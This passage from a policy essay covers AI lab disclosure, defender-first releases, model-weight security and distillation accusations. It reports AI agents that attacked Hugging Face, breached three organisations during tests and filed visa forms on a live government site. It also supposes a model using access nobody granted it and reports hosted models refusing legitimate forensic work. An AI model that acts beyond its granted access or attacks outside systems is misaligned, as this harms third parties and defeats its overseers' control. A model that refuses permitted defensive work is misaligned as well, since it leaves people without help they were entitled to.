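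This plan centres on the most sensitive figure in Charnock and colleagues' framework but keeps it confidential. Developers would publish summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight. Knowingly false disclosures would bring penalties, but no developer would be penalised merely for a truthful one, which should make labs a little less afraid to examine themselves closely.

The government would also publish an annual report combining the developers' figures, which could reveal confidential information because the plan covers only a handful of companies. If two developers filed and the government published their average, each could work out the other's figure exactly. With five, a developer could still calculate the average of its four rivals and see whether that average had jumped. The government could publish broad ranges or delay the report by a year or two, but then the public would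 learn less about a field that changes within months.

Labs already publish some general statements that seem safe to disclose. OpenAI has said that its agents can do some research tasks that would take a skilled person several days, and that AI does not yet drive its own improvement from one generation to the next. Readers learn something about the direction of research from these statements, which don't reveal OpenAI's computing budget to rivals, but they have to trust OpenAI that the statements are accurate.

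Another limit of periodic reporting is that each report comes after the use has begun. With a 90-day cycle, the invented model could have been writing training code since January before anyone outside heard of it in April. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested mandatory risk assessments before a lab trains an advanced model or deploys it internally. He also raised the possibility of making labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Outsiders could then examine the evidence while it might still change what the lab does. The wait would burden a lab far more than a report does, because the lab would lose up to three months of the model's most valuable work.

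### What a system card is for

In June the lab has more reason to be open. Far more people now depend on the model, and attackers can study it by using it, so keeping the model's general behaviour secret gives less protection. Theft also matters somewhat less, because competitors will soon have models of similar ability.

The system card has two main groups of readers. Users want to know what the model does badly, how often it makes things up or exceeds its instructions, and what happens to requests it refuses. Deployers, the companies that build the model into their own products, need to know under what conditions the lab tested it. Suppose the invented model finds serious security flaws with its safeguards off but declines to look for them with the safeguards on. A deployer needs to know both results, and whether the version it is buying includes those safeguards or it has to supply its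 own. If a bank connects the model to customer accounts, the lab should also tell the bank about any test in which the model used access nobody had given it.

Readers can interpret a score only if they know how the lab obtained it. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes requiring each developer to explain in its safety framework how it tests for every covered risk and why those methods are sufficient. Developers would have to publish the results for a public model when they release it, and further risk reports at regular intervals afterwards. The later reports matter because deployers will use the model in ways the lab never tested.

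A card can also describe how a lab used and tested the model before release. Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Mythos Preview widely late in its development, and that it had set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment before wide internal deployment. Disclosing the length of the test lets readers judge whether it was long enough, and some will think a day rather short for a model that would help build others.

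A lab may reasonably leave out its training methods, exactly how its filters work, and any successful attack it hasn't yet defended against. It may also withhold dangerous test questions, because they could teach someone how to cause harm and because later models might learn the answers in training, which would spoil the test. Charnock and colleagues accept a short delay before a lab publicly names the earlier model a new one derives from, if regulators and auditors already know.

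Even if a lab omits those details, it should disclose that a test went badly or never took place. An attacker gains little from learning that the lab ran out of time to test for manipulation, but a deployer might delay a product because of it. The lab can publish the result and withhold the method. It should also disclose if it tested an earlier version than the one it is releasing, because safety can change in the last weeks of training.

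Labs leave government reviews out of their disclosures more often than they need to. Neither the companies nor the administration have to publish the results of the voluntary federal reviews, or even say that one took place, and as of September the White House had kept the testing framework confidential. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say that the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", but deployers can't act on that description. A lab could add a sentence to the card about what officials examined and whether the lab changed anything as a result. That would be more useful and need not reveal any weakness.

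### How quickly labs reported the incidents of 2026

By September, the invented lab has had an incident, and several groups need to hear about it at different speeds. The company whose system the model entered needs to know within hours what the model reached and what it may have left behind. Other labs need enough detail to check their own tests for the same fault. The public needs to know that it happened and how serious it was, but can wait a little for a full explanation. The lab can justifiably withhold technical details that would help an attacker get in the same way until the affected company has fixed the weakness, but it should still tell that company what happened.

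Incidents this year followed very different timetables. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably the attackers, and then moved to contain them. It published that report on 26 August, the same day METR published an independent investigation.

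In this case, Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did. The week between the attack and OpenAI's discovery of it was the most harmful part of the delay, because Hugging Face had to respond without the agents' records and OpenAI had not yet contained the agents. The 37 days that followed are easier to defend, because OpenAI had to reconstruct what many agents had done, and a hasty account might have sent other labs looking for the wrong fault. But a lab can say within days that its model was responsible and that it has stopped the activity, and explain the causes later.

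Anthropic's case took longer to become public. In *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anadolu Agency reported that the company had disclosed the breaches on 30 July. They happened during misconfigured tests and dated back to April, so at least three months passed between the earliest breach and the public account. During that time, other labs with a similar mistake in their tests had no warning from Anthropic's experience. A lab can tell the affected organisations privately long before it publishes, so they should not have to wait for the public account before they can search their systems.

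One of the models involved was internal. Rules that require disclosure only at release would not have covered it at the time, even though it had already affected people outside the company.

Another incident did little harm. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. The public knew of it by 17 October, when Jay Clayton, head of the administration's AI task force, discussed it in a television interview. He said that officials had told Anthropic to help those affected, repair their systems and prevent a repetition. The task force is considering mandatory incident reports, which might cover cases like this one. Other developers would want to know that agents under test had been filling in forms on a live government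 site, even if a lab might think the incident too minor to announce.

Policymakers took up the subject soon after these cases. In *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*, Rocco presented the August plan as a response to gaps in oversight that incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had exposed.

Disclosure can be delayed both before and after a lab discovers an incident. OpenAI took 91 days to discover the wallet incident and about three weeks to publish. In the Hugging Face incident, it took about a week to identify its own agents and more than five weeks to publish the technical report. A stricter disclosure policy could have shortened the delays in publishing, but not the 91 days before discovery. Most reporting deadlines have the same limit because they start when the company discovers something, including the four business days that Americans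 for Responsible Innovation proposes for changes in automated research. A lab with poor monitoring can meet every such deadline and still warn people months late. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking for the date of the event as well as the date of discovery, and treating a long gap between them as a finding in itself.

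## Who is delayed when a lab withholds a model

A lab that withholds a model or a method to keep it from attackers also keeps it from the people who defend against them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines which of the two groups gains more when researchers publish.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote shortly after the dispute over GPT-2, in which researchers had borrowed many of their arguments from computer security. In that field, someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker first and everyone else later. The maker can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. Disclosure therefore tends to help defenders, at least once the maker has had time to act. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that AI research works the same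 way.

### What decides whether publication helps attackers

Publication helps attackers only if they would not have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from each other, and if they understand the research and have whatever else the attack requires. A well-funded spy agency can use almost any paper but could probably have done the work itself, while a petty criminal who could not have done the work may not be able to use the paper either. Publication adds most for attackers between these extremes, whom Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability.

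Who is delayed depends on what the lab withholds. Withholding a scientific insight delays strong groups that had narrowly missed it. Withholding code delays weaker groups, since strong ones could write it from the paper. Withholding weights delays people who could run a model but could not afford to train it.

The same two conditions apply to defenders, who also need a solution that works and is practical to deploy widely. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors, and owners could do little except replace their locks. Some knowledge, such as a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, has almost no defensive use. Criminals have also used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. That fraud exploits people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which a software update cannot change.

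Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They considered only security, so a lab could accept their conclusion and still publish for the sake of science or economic growth.

AI models that find software flaws fit this conclusion awkwardly, because Shevlane and Dafoe thought digital systems were the easiest to patch. For these models, the balance depends on whether people can write and install patches as fast as the models find flaws.

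### Risk compared with what is already available

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that a risk assessment should count only the marginal risk of open weights, meaning the risk they add to what attackers can already do with search engines, hacking tools and other AI models. A model that explains a virus adds little risk if an encyclopedia explains it equally well.

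An assessment of this kind has six steps. The assessor identifies the threat and likely attackers, the risk that exists without the open model, and the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily society could defend against it, and states what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. The incomplete studies could not show on their own that open weights had increased the danger, though this did not make them wrong.

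Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had tools for it and defenders could use AI too. But they judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Open models had made such images much easier to produce and could run on a phone, and the victims gained no protection from having the model themselves.

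The low rating for software flaws was a judgement about the models of early 2024. It was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improvements in models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. A lab with a much stronger model has to repeat the assessment.

Marginal risk can also mislead when several labs use it at once. Suppose ten labs have similar unreleased models. Each could say that its own release would add little because the other nine will probably release theirs, and all ten might then release a capability that attackers would otherwise have lacked. Shevlane and Dafoe would reject this argument, because they tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Their question is the better test while a few labs hold a capability and none has released it. Once anyone can download an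 equivalent, a lab can't keep the capability from attackers by withholding its own model, and marginal risk is the better guide.

### How much a release adds for each group

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) turns this reasoning into a calculation that treats each group of users separately. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Commey chose the inputs for illustration rather than estimating them from data. The calculation can show which facts a decision depends on, but not what a lab should do with a particular model.

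Withholding a model affects three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, have the means to look for a substitute, including through theft or distillation. Distributed defenders are the many independent maintainers and organisations that protect software. Opportunists attack only when it takes little money and effort.

Commey gives each group a rate λ (lambda) at which it finds a substitute. The group's chance of finding one in the next week doesn't depend on how long it has already searched, and the average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that it still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If the model would give the group capability worth q, an immediate release adds the full q at that time if the group would otherwise still have no substitute, and nothing if it would already have found one. The average gain is therefore q × e^(−λt).

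With q = 1 and Commey's baseline rates, the results are:

| Group | λ | Average wait for a substitute | Added after 1 year | Added after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State adversary | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Opportunist with no substitute | about 0 | indefinite | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |

On these figures, when the lab withholds the model, defenders lose more capability than the state adversary, which probably would have found another route by the end of the year. Opportunists lose the most because they have no other route.

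Whether to release therefore depends heavily on the opportunists. Suppose that one unit of capability lets an attacker do as much harm as it lets a defender do good, and that the three groups count equally. After a year, release has added 0.50 to defence and 1.39 to attack. Defenders would have to do almost three times as much good with each unit for the benefits of release to match the harm, and that ignores the added risk of being unable to recall the weights. If opportunists couldn't use the model, for instance because it needed rare expertise, release would do more good than harm.

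The order of the first two groups can also change. If defenders find substitutes quickly (λ = 1.5) and the state finds them slowly (λ = 0.2), release adds 0.82 for the state and 0.22 for defenders. A capability that is much more useful for attack than for defence can have the same effect. If q = 5 and λ = 2 for the state, and q = 1 and λ = 0.5 for defenders, release adds 0.68 for the state and 0.61 for defenders, even though the state finds substitutes four times as fast.

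The assumption that opportunists never find a substitute looks doubtful over a full year. Commey cites the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, which found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If an equivalent open-weight model appears after six months, everyone who can run it has a substitute. Withholding would have delayed every group by about six months, and by the end of the year the lab's own release would add almost nothing for any of them.

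It would also have delayed them together, whereas Commey assumes that each group finds its substitute independently. That assumption fits a theft better than a rival's public release. Even after a public release, some people wait longer than others. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, but recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, which few small organisations or petty criminals have.

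### Whether defenders can use a head start

A defender-first release is meant to delay attackers without delaying the defenders who matter most. The head start helps those defenders only if they put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the lab releases the model to everyone.

Commey gives a formula for the chance of this. Let μ (mu) be the rate at which the selected defenders deploy protection, λ the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and τ (tau) the length of the window in years. The chance of success is

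μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)).

The first part is the chance that the defenders would finish first if the window never closed. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

At baseline, λ is 0.95 and μ is 2.5, so defenders need about five months on average. With these values, a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time. In a second example, where defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and adversaries are fast (λ = 4), the same window succeeds only 11% of the time.

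Extending the window beyond six months has limited benefit. At baseline, a six-month window gives a 60% chance of success, and a window that never closed would give 72%. In the slow-defender example, no window can raise the chance above one in nine, but doubling the defenders' speed would raise the chance of success within a year from 11% to 20%. A lab in that position would do better to spend money on helping people install fixes than to keep the model private for longer.

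The formula describes one representative deployment. It leaves out patches that don't work, recipients who leak the model, and defenders the lab did not select.

### What defenders did with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic ran the best-documented defender-first release so far. In April 2026 it introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The company gave about 50 organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. In June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including organisations in power, water and healthcare, sectors the first group had barely covered.

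Organisations that checked their own code could act fast. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws in the first month that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. But business customers also patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. Anthropic says they were fast largely because they were fixing their own code. For these customers, control over the code may have mattered more than access to the strongest model.

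Patching went more slowly for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself. For most findings, someone then had to reproduce the flaw, reassess its severity and write a report before the maintainers could start on a fix. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 flaws disclosed to maintainers and 97 known patches as of 22 May. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 disclosed and 629 patched. The patched share had risen from 6% to 12%, but the number of disclosed flaws without a known patch had nearly tripled.

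VulnCheck, a security company that has followed the project since April, gives a much lower fix rate in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), with 217 fixes for 37,966 findings. The 37,966 app ​ears to consist of what Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls candidates, meaning every crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced before anyone checked it. Maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. The 217 covers only fixes marked in Anthropic's public ledger, and VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic. The 629 patches for 5,087 disclosed flaws are a fairer measure of how well maintainers kept up, though both counts come from Anthropic.

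VulnCheck has stronger evidence about the quality of the reports. It examined the outcomes of 34 published reports about curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The reports came from a newer Anthropic service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 because they were not security flaws, confirmed six as low in severity and had not yet assessed nine. Mistaken reports take maintainers' time away from real flaws, so a defender-first release can slow the deployment it depends on.

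Anthropic's counts allow a rough estimate of Commey's deployment rate, μ. If the company disclosed its 5,087 flaws evenly between April and November, and 12% have been patched, μ is about 0.5, as in the slow-defender example. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. If attackers got a substitute on that schedule, λ would be between 1 and 2, and a one-year head start would succeed for only 18% to 26% of open-source flaws. The true share could be lower because users still have to install each patch, or higher because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement. It is probably much higher for the partners' own code.

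Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws so far, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The number could also be low because maintainers fixed most of the flaws before attackers knew about them. Ruling out either explanation would require knowing what attackers would have done with the model.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found the early data suspicious because almost none of the flaws had patches, and objected that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details. If other models could already find the same flaws, attackers had substitutes from the start, and the restriction delayed few of them. VulnCheck found some support for this. Several patches predated Anthropic's reports, and another organisation, AISLE, had found and fixed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before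 Anthropic reported it. Anthropic agrees that generally available models can find many flaws, but says that they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. A lab therefore has to look for substitutes for each ability separately, since attackers may already have had one for finding flaws but not for turning them into working attacks.

OpenAI also restricted its GPT-6 Astra model. To judge whether that restriction gave defenders a head start, outsiders would need to know how many flaws the recipients reported, how many of those the software's owners fixed, and how soon. Anthropic has published counts of this kind for Mythos Preview.

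### The security case for and against open weights

The group a lab selects for access can be far smaller than the group that needs protection. By June, Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations to Glasswing, but it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Releasing a model's weights openly makes it available to everyone who can run it, including maintainers of obscure programs whom no lab would think to invite. It also lets outside researchers examine the model itself.

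A lab's safeguards can also stop defenders from using a model they are allowed to use. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents, its staff first tried commercial models through their APIs. Commey recounts that the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines, which also kept the evidence away from outside AI companies.

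Nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse this kind of work, or how long the investigation would have taken without GLM 5.2. The case also supports narrower measures than releasing the weights to everyone. A lab could give vetted responders a copy to run themselves, or set up an emergency mode that lifts the restrictions for a named team during a specific incident and keeps a log for later review. Either would have worked for Hugging Face if someone had arranged it beforehand.

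A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer recall the model, monitor its use or ensure that its safeguards last, and low running costs let more people misuse it. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that one long run on a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two both open-weight models. These estimates use advertised prices and cover only the use of the model, so a real attack would cost more. Poor defenders also benefit from the low price, but they still need time to check and install each fix.

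CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out soon after an American executive order of October 2023 that people who prioritize safety disagree about open models. Some want many people to be able to inspect a model for faults, while others worry more about people exploiting those faults. The benefit and the risk probably vary by capability. Many defenders can use a model that finds software flaws, but hardly any can use one that makes abusive images.

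A lab that releases weights can still include safeguards. A skilled attacker will remove them, but many opportunists won't bother. In the baseline case, Commey assumes that removable safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the protection the model gives defenders by 13%. With those figures, the safeguards are worth including. They would not be if they deterred hardly anyone and often blocked legitimate security work.

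### Comparing four release policies

Commey compares four policies by adding up the benefits of access over time, then subtracting the harm and a one-off penalty for irreversible losses. In this calculation, harm grows faster than the gap between attackers' and defenders' capabilities, and future years count for less than the present one.

Because nobody knows the right inputs, Commey chose a range for each of 13 of them, spread 2,048 combinations evenly across these ranges, and recorded which policy came out best in each. A second set of combinations used wider ranges:

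| Policy | What the lab does | Best in, main ranges | Best in, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes weights with removable safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first release | Gives selected defenders the model, then publishes safeguarded weights | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | Keeps the weights and decides who may use the model | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes weights with few safeguards | 6.8% | 10.6% |

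Safeguarded open weights were the best option in 43.6% of the combinations Commey decided to test. That share would be the probability that they are the right choice only if each combination were equally likely to describe the real world, and there is no evidence for that. Someone who expects a lot of opportunistic misuse would test more combinations of that kind and find controlled access best more often. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of cases in the quarter of the main range with the least misuse, and in 38.2% of cases in the quarter with the most.

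Widening the ranges almost doubled the share for controlled access and brought it nearly level with safeguarded open weights. Narrowing the ranges cut that share to 7.7%. Defender-first release came first in 642 combinations, but in 118 of them it beat the next policy so narrowly that Commey treats the result as nearly a tie.

In Commey's analysis, the share for controlled access varied more with the assumed benefits of wider access, such as privacy, competition and local control, than with how quickly adversaries find substitutes. The share fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as Commey raised the assumed benefits, and from 25.3% to 12.9% between the slowest and fastest quarters of the range of substitution speeds. Two labs could agree completely about who is delayed and still choose different policies because they value these benefits differently.

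At the baseline values, the best policy is a defender-first release with a window of 1.72 years, which is slightly better than publishing safeguarded weights immediately. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation, because the calculation capped the window at two years and the answer fell close to the cap. The result also depends on defenders deploying protection about five times as fast as the rough estimate for open-source maintainers under Glasswing.

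A lab could replace some of the assumed inputs with measurements. During a defender-first release, it can record how long each recipient takes to install a fix after getting access, and how often its safeguards refuse legitimate defensive work. The time adversaries need to find a substitute is much harder to observe, because those who succeed have reason to hide it. Commey suggests a lab reconsider its decision when someone else publishes comparable weights, when the cost of running such models falls sharply, or when the fixes that justified the delay have not arrived.

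## Secrecy against state spies and against commercial rivals

A lab that withholds a model or a method still has to stop others from taking it. Foreign intelligence services and competing companies may both try. A state may want a model for its military, its spies or its own AI industry. It can hack, bribe, threaten and eavesdrop, and another country's courts have little power over it. A rival company wants to sell a product as good as the lab's. It can read the lab's papers, hire its researchers and study its products, and most of this is legal. It also usually has property and customers that a lawsuit could put at risk.

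Not publishing a method hinders a rival that relies on published work, but it doesn't stop a spy who is already reading the researchers' messages. A lab can therefore keep a method secret from a state only while its security keeps that state's spies out.

### The attackers each security level should stop

RAND's five-level security scale, mentioned earlier, comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published in 2024. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker, described by what it can spend on a single operation:

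| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but already have access |
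| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The higher security levels offer less assurance. A level 4 system will probably stop most standard operations by such groups, while a level 5 system could only "plausibly" be claimed to stop most of their top-priority operations. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, and a leading AI model is an obvious target for one. Delaney and Acharya wrote in 2025 that training such a model cost close to $1 billion. A state that spent $10 million on each attempt and failed nine times out of ten would spend $100 million per success, about a tenth of the training cost.

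Labs say little about the security level they have reached, and Delaney and Acharya thought it impossible to say exactly which level each company was at. Google said its security for Gemini 2.5 was in line with level 2, which means it aimed to stop a single hacker with a few weeks and $10,000. Level 2 does not cover organised criminals or disgruntled employees, let alone intelligence agencies.

The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, also says that labs do not publish their security level and that researchers' laptops sometimes still hold weights. RAND's level 2 allows weights only on servers, so a lab that kept them on laptops would not meet it, however good its other defences. The speaker expects labs to confine weights to data centres over time.

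Delaney and Acharya say Level 5 would cost more than any one company could afford. Cutting research networks off from the outside world would also slow the work and deter recruits who are used to an open culture, so a lab that did it alone could fall behind its competitors. A first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* now gives data centres requirements to build towards, but that does not mean any lab has met them.

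### Whether silence protects a secret that spies can steal

Withholding a model keeps it from hostile states only if they cannot steal it, and a lab at level 2 has no good grounds for assuming they cannot.

How well withholding a model keeps it from a hostile agency depends on the lab's security. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab keeps a model private for a year and the agency has a 60% chance of stealing it in that time. Withholding then has a 40% chance of working. Better security that cut the chance of theft to 20% would raise this to 80%, so without it the lab gets only about half the benefit it could have. The benefit is smaller still if the agency could soon find a substitute elsewhere.

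A stolen model is less widely available than a published one. A state that steals a model has good reason to keep the theft quiet, because using the model openly could alert the lab and passing it on would help other states. Petty criminals would probably still not have the model, but neither would independent researchers and most defenders. Poor security can therefore leave only the lab and its most capable adversary with access.

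A lab that cites foreign spies as its reason for secrecy should be able to say which attackers its security would stop. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether withholding the model keeps it from spies or only from everyone else.

### Weights in a data centre, methods in people's heads

Algorithmic secrets are harder to confine than a model's weights, which a lab can keep on a few guarded servers, controlling every copy. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's earlier work to these secrets in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, and found them in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories. Some are small enough to explain in a few sentences, and the most valuable are not reliably the hardest to steal. Experts at their workshop said that even the attention mechanism, a central part of today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone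 call.

In 2023, for example, a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal communications and, as Delaney and Acharya recount, obtained information about how its researchers design models. Better security for the model weights would not have prevented that.

A stolen training method is most useful to a well-equipped state or a rival lab, which has the chips, data and engineers to improve several generations of models with it. Stolen weights are most useful to a group that could never have trained the model, because it can run the model at once, though the model becomes outdated as better ones appear. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a group unable to use a method could still sell it to one that can, and that stolen weights may reveal some of the methods used to make them.

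The pace of research limits how long a method stays valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. A secret method that halves the computing power a lab needs is worth about eight months of the field's average progress. A rival without it could reach the lab's present efficiency by other means in roughly that time, although the lab would have improved too. Some methods give an advantage for only a few weeks, and others for years.

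Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence, with each employee learning only the secrets needed for their own work. At level 2 this is an informal habit. At level 3 a lab would ban personal devices from AI research and monitor staff for unusual behaviour. At level 4 it would review what staff publish, restrict their foreign travel and make them report certain relationships. It would also forbid AI coding assistants that run outside its own systems. At level 5 all work on the secrets would take place at approved sites, possibly with living quarters attached.

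These levels are estimates of what would work, based on published cases and the judgement of 20 experts whom RAND consulted in 2025. The experts worried most about people, including employees who let something slip in conversation or at a conference. They thought even amateurs could carry out some attacks, such as using exposed passwords or exploiting former employees. They agreed that the strictest measures would improve security and be very expensive, but disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense.

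Strict separation is a particular problem in AI research because people often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. It would also make it harder for a lab's safety researchers to work with outsiders. If a lab expects rivals to rediscover most of its methods anyway, it might sensibly protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2, a combination that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention.

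### How rivals learn from papers, staff and products

A lab can keep its papers from rivals by not publishing them, but it has much less control over what rivals learn from its former employees. Even without handing over confidential files, an engineer who changes jobs brings years of experience of what works and what fails, and nobody can neatly separate that from the old employer's secrets. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired its engineers to get at its trade secrets. The hires alone prove little, because a company making this claim has to show that the new employer obtained or used particular secrets.

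Labs also reveal information through their products. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that outsiders can infer part of a model's architecture from its test results, outputs and response speed. A subtle training trick may leave no trace, but the idea of a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, was easy to notice and imitate once such models were on sale. By selling one, a lab shows its competitors that the approach works, even if it never publishes a paper.

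Distillation goes further, because the rival uses the product's answers to a very large number of questions as training data. This requires neither the weights nor the original training method. The rival still has to train its own model, which acquires some of the original's abilities but may lack others. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations therefore overstates the case when he says, in Mint's *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats*, that China is "in effect" stealing the weights of the best American models.

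Labs distil their own models all the time to make smaller, cheaper versions. They object when rivals distil those models without permission, but a lab can prevent this completely only by not selling the model.

### What the distillation accusations establish

OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026 that the Chinese lab DeepSeek was distilling OpenAI's models to "free-ride" on American work, as Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports. On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs, Moonshot and MiniMax, of sending Claude more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*,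 MiniMax sent over 13 million of the requests and allegedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. If so, Anthropic had at most a day before a competitor began to copy the new model's capabilities.

In September Anthropic accused at least seven Chinese labs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* gives figures for five of them. They cover periods of different lengths, so daily averages are easier to compare:

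| Lab | Exchanges Anthropic attributed to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

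Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that operators linked to Alibaba allegedly added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Alibaba then allegedly trained its Qwen models on the results. Moonshot is accused of secretly forwarding some of its customers' questions to Claude and showing them Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model.

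These claims need different kinds of evidence. Anthropic could count the requests on its own servers. The identical instruction is good evidence that a single operation ran the accounts, as Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) explains, but weaker evidence of who ran it. Anthropic could not watch Alibaba train its models, so it must have inferred that part or learned it in some other way. The figures don't measure how much the Chinese models improved. Distillation could have improved them substantially, or most of the improvement could have come from their developers' own research.

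The US government supported the general accusation. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that on 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies and said the Chinese government was probably aware of what they were doing. Awareness is weaker than direction, but it blurs the line between a commercial rival and a state. A state has less need to send spies for a capability if it can get it from its own companies' distillation.

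China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a former head of the research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that Anthropic later accused too, said that distillation was common practice and that Anthropic wanted to hold back China's AI industry. Distillation is common practice, but that does not answer the charge of using false accounts. Computer Weekly adds that people have accused American labs of training on others' work without permission. That weakens the labs' moral complaint but has no bearing on whether the accounts were fraudulent.

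So it is fairly well established that somebody extracted Claude's answers on a very large scale. The evidence about who did it comes from the company that was copied and from its government. How much the copiers benefited is unknown.

### Legal remedies against each adversary

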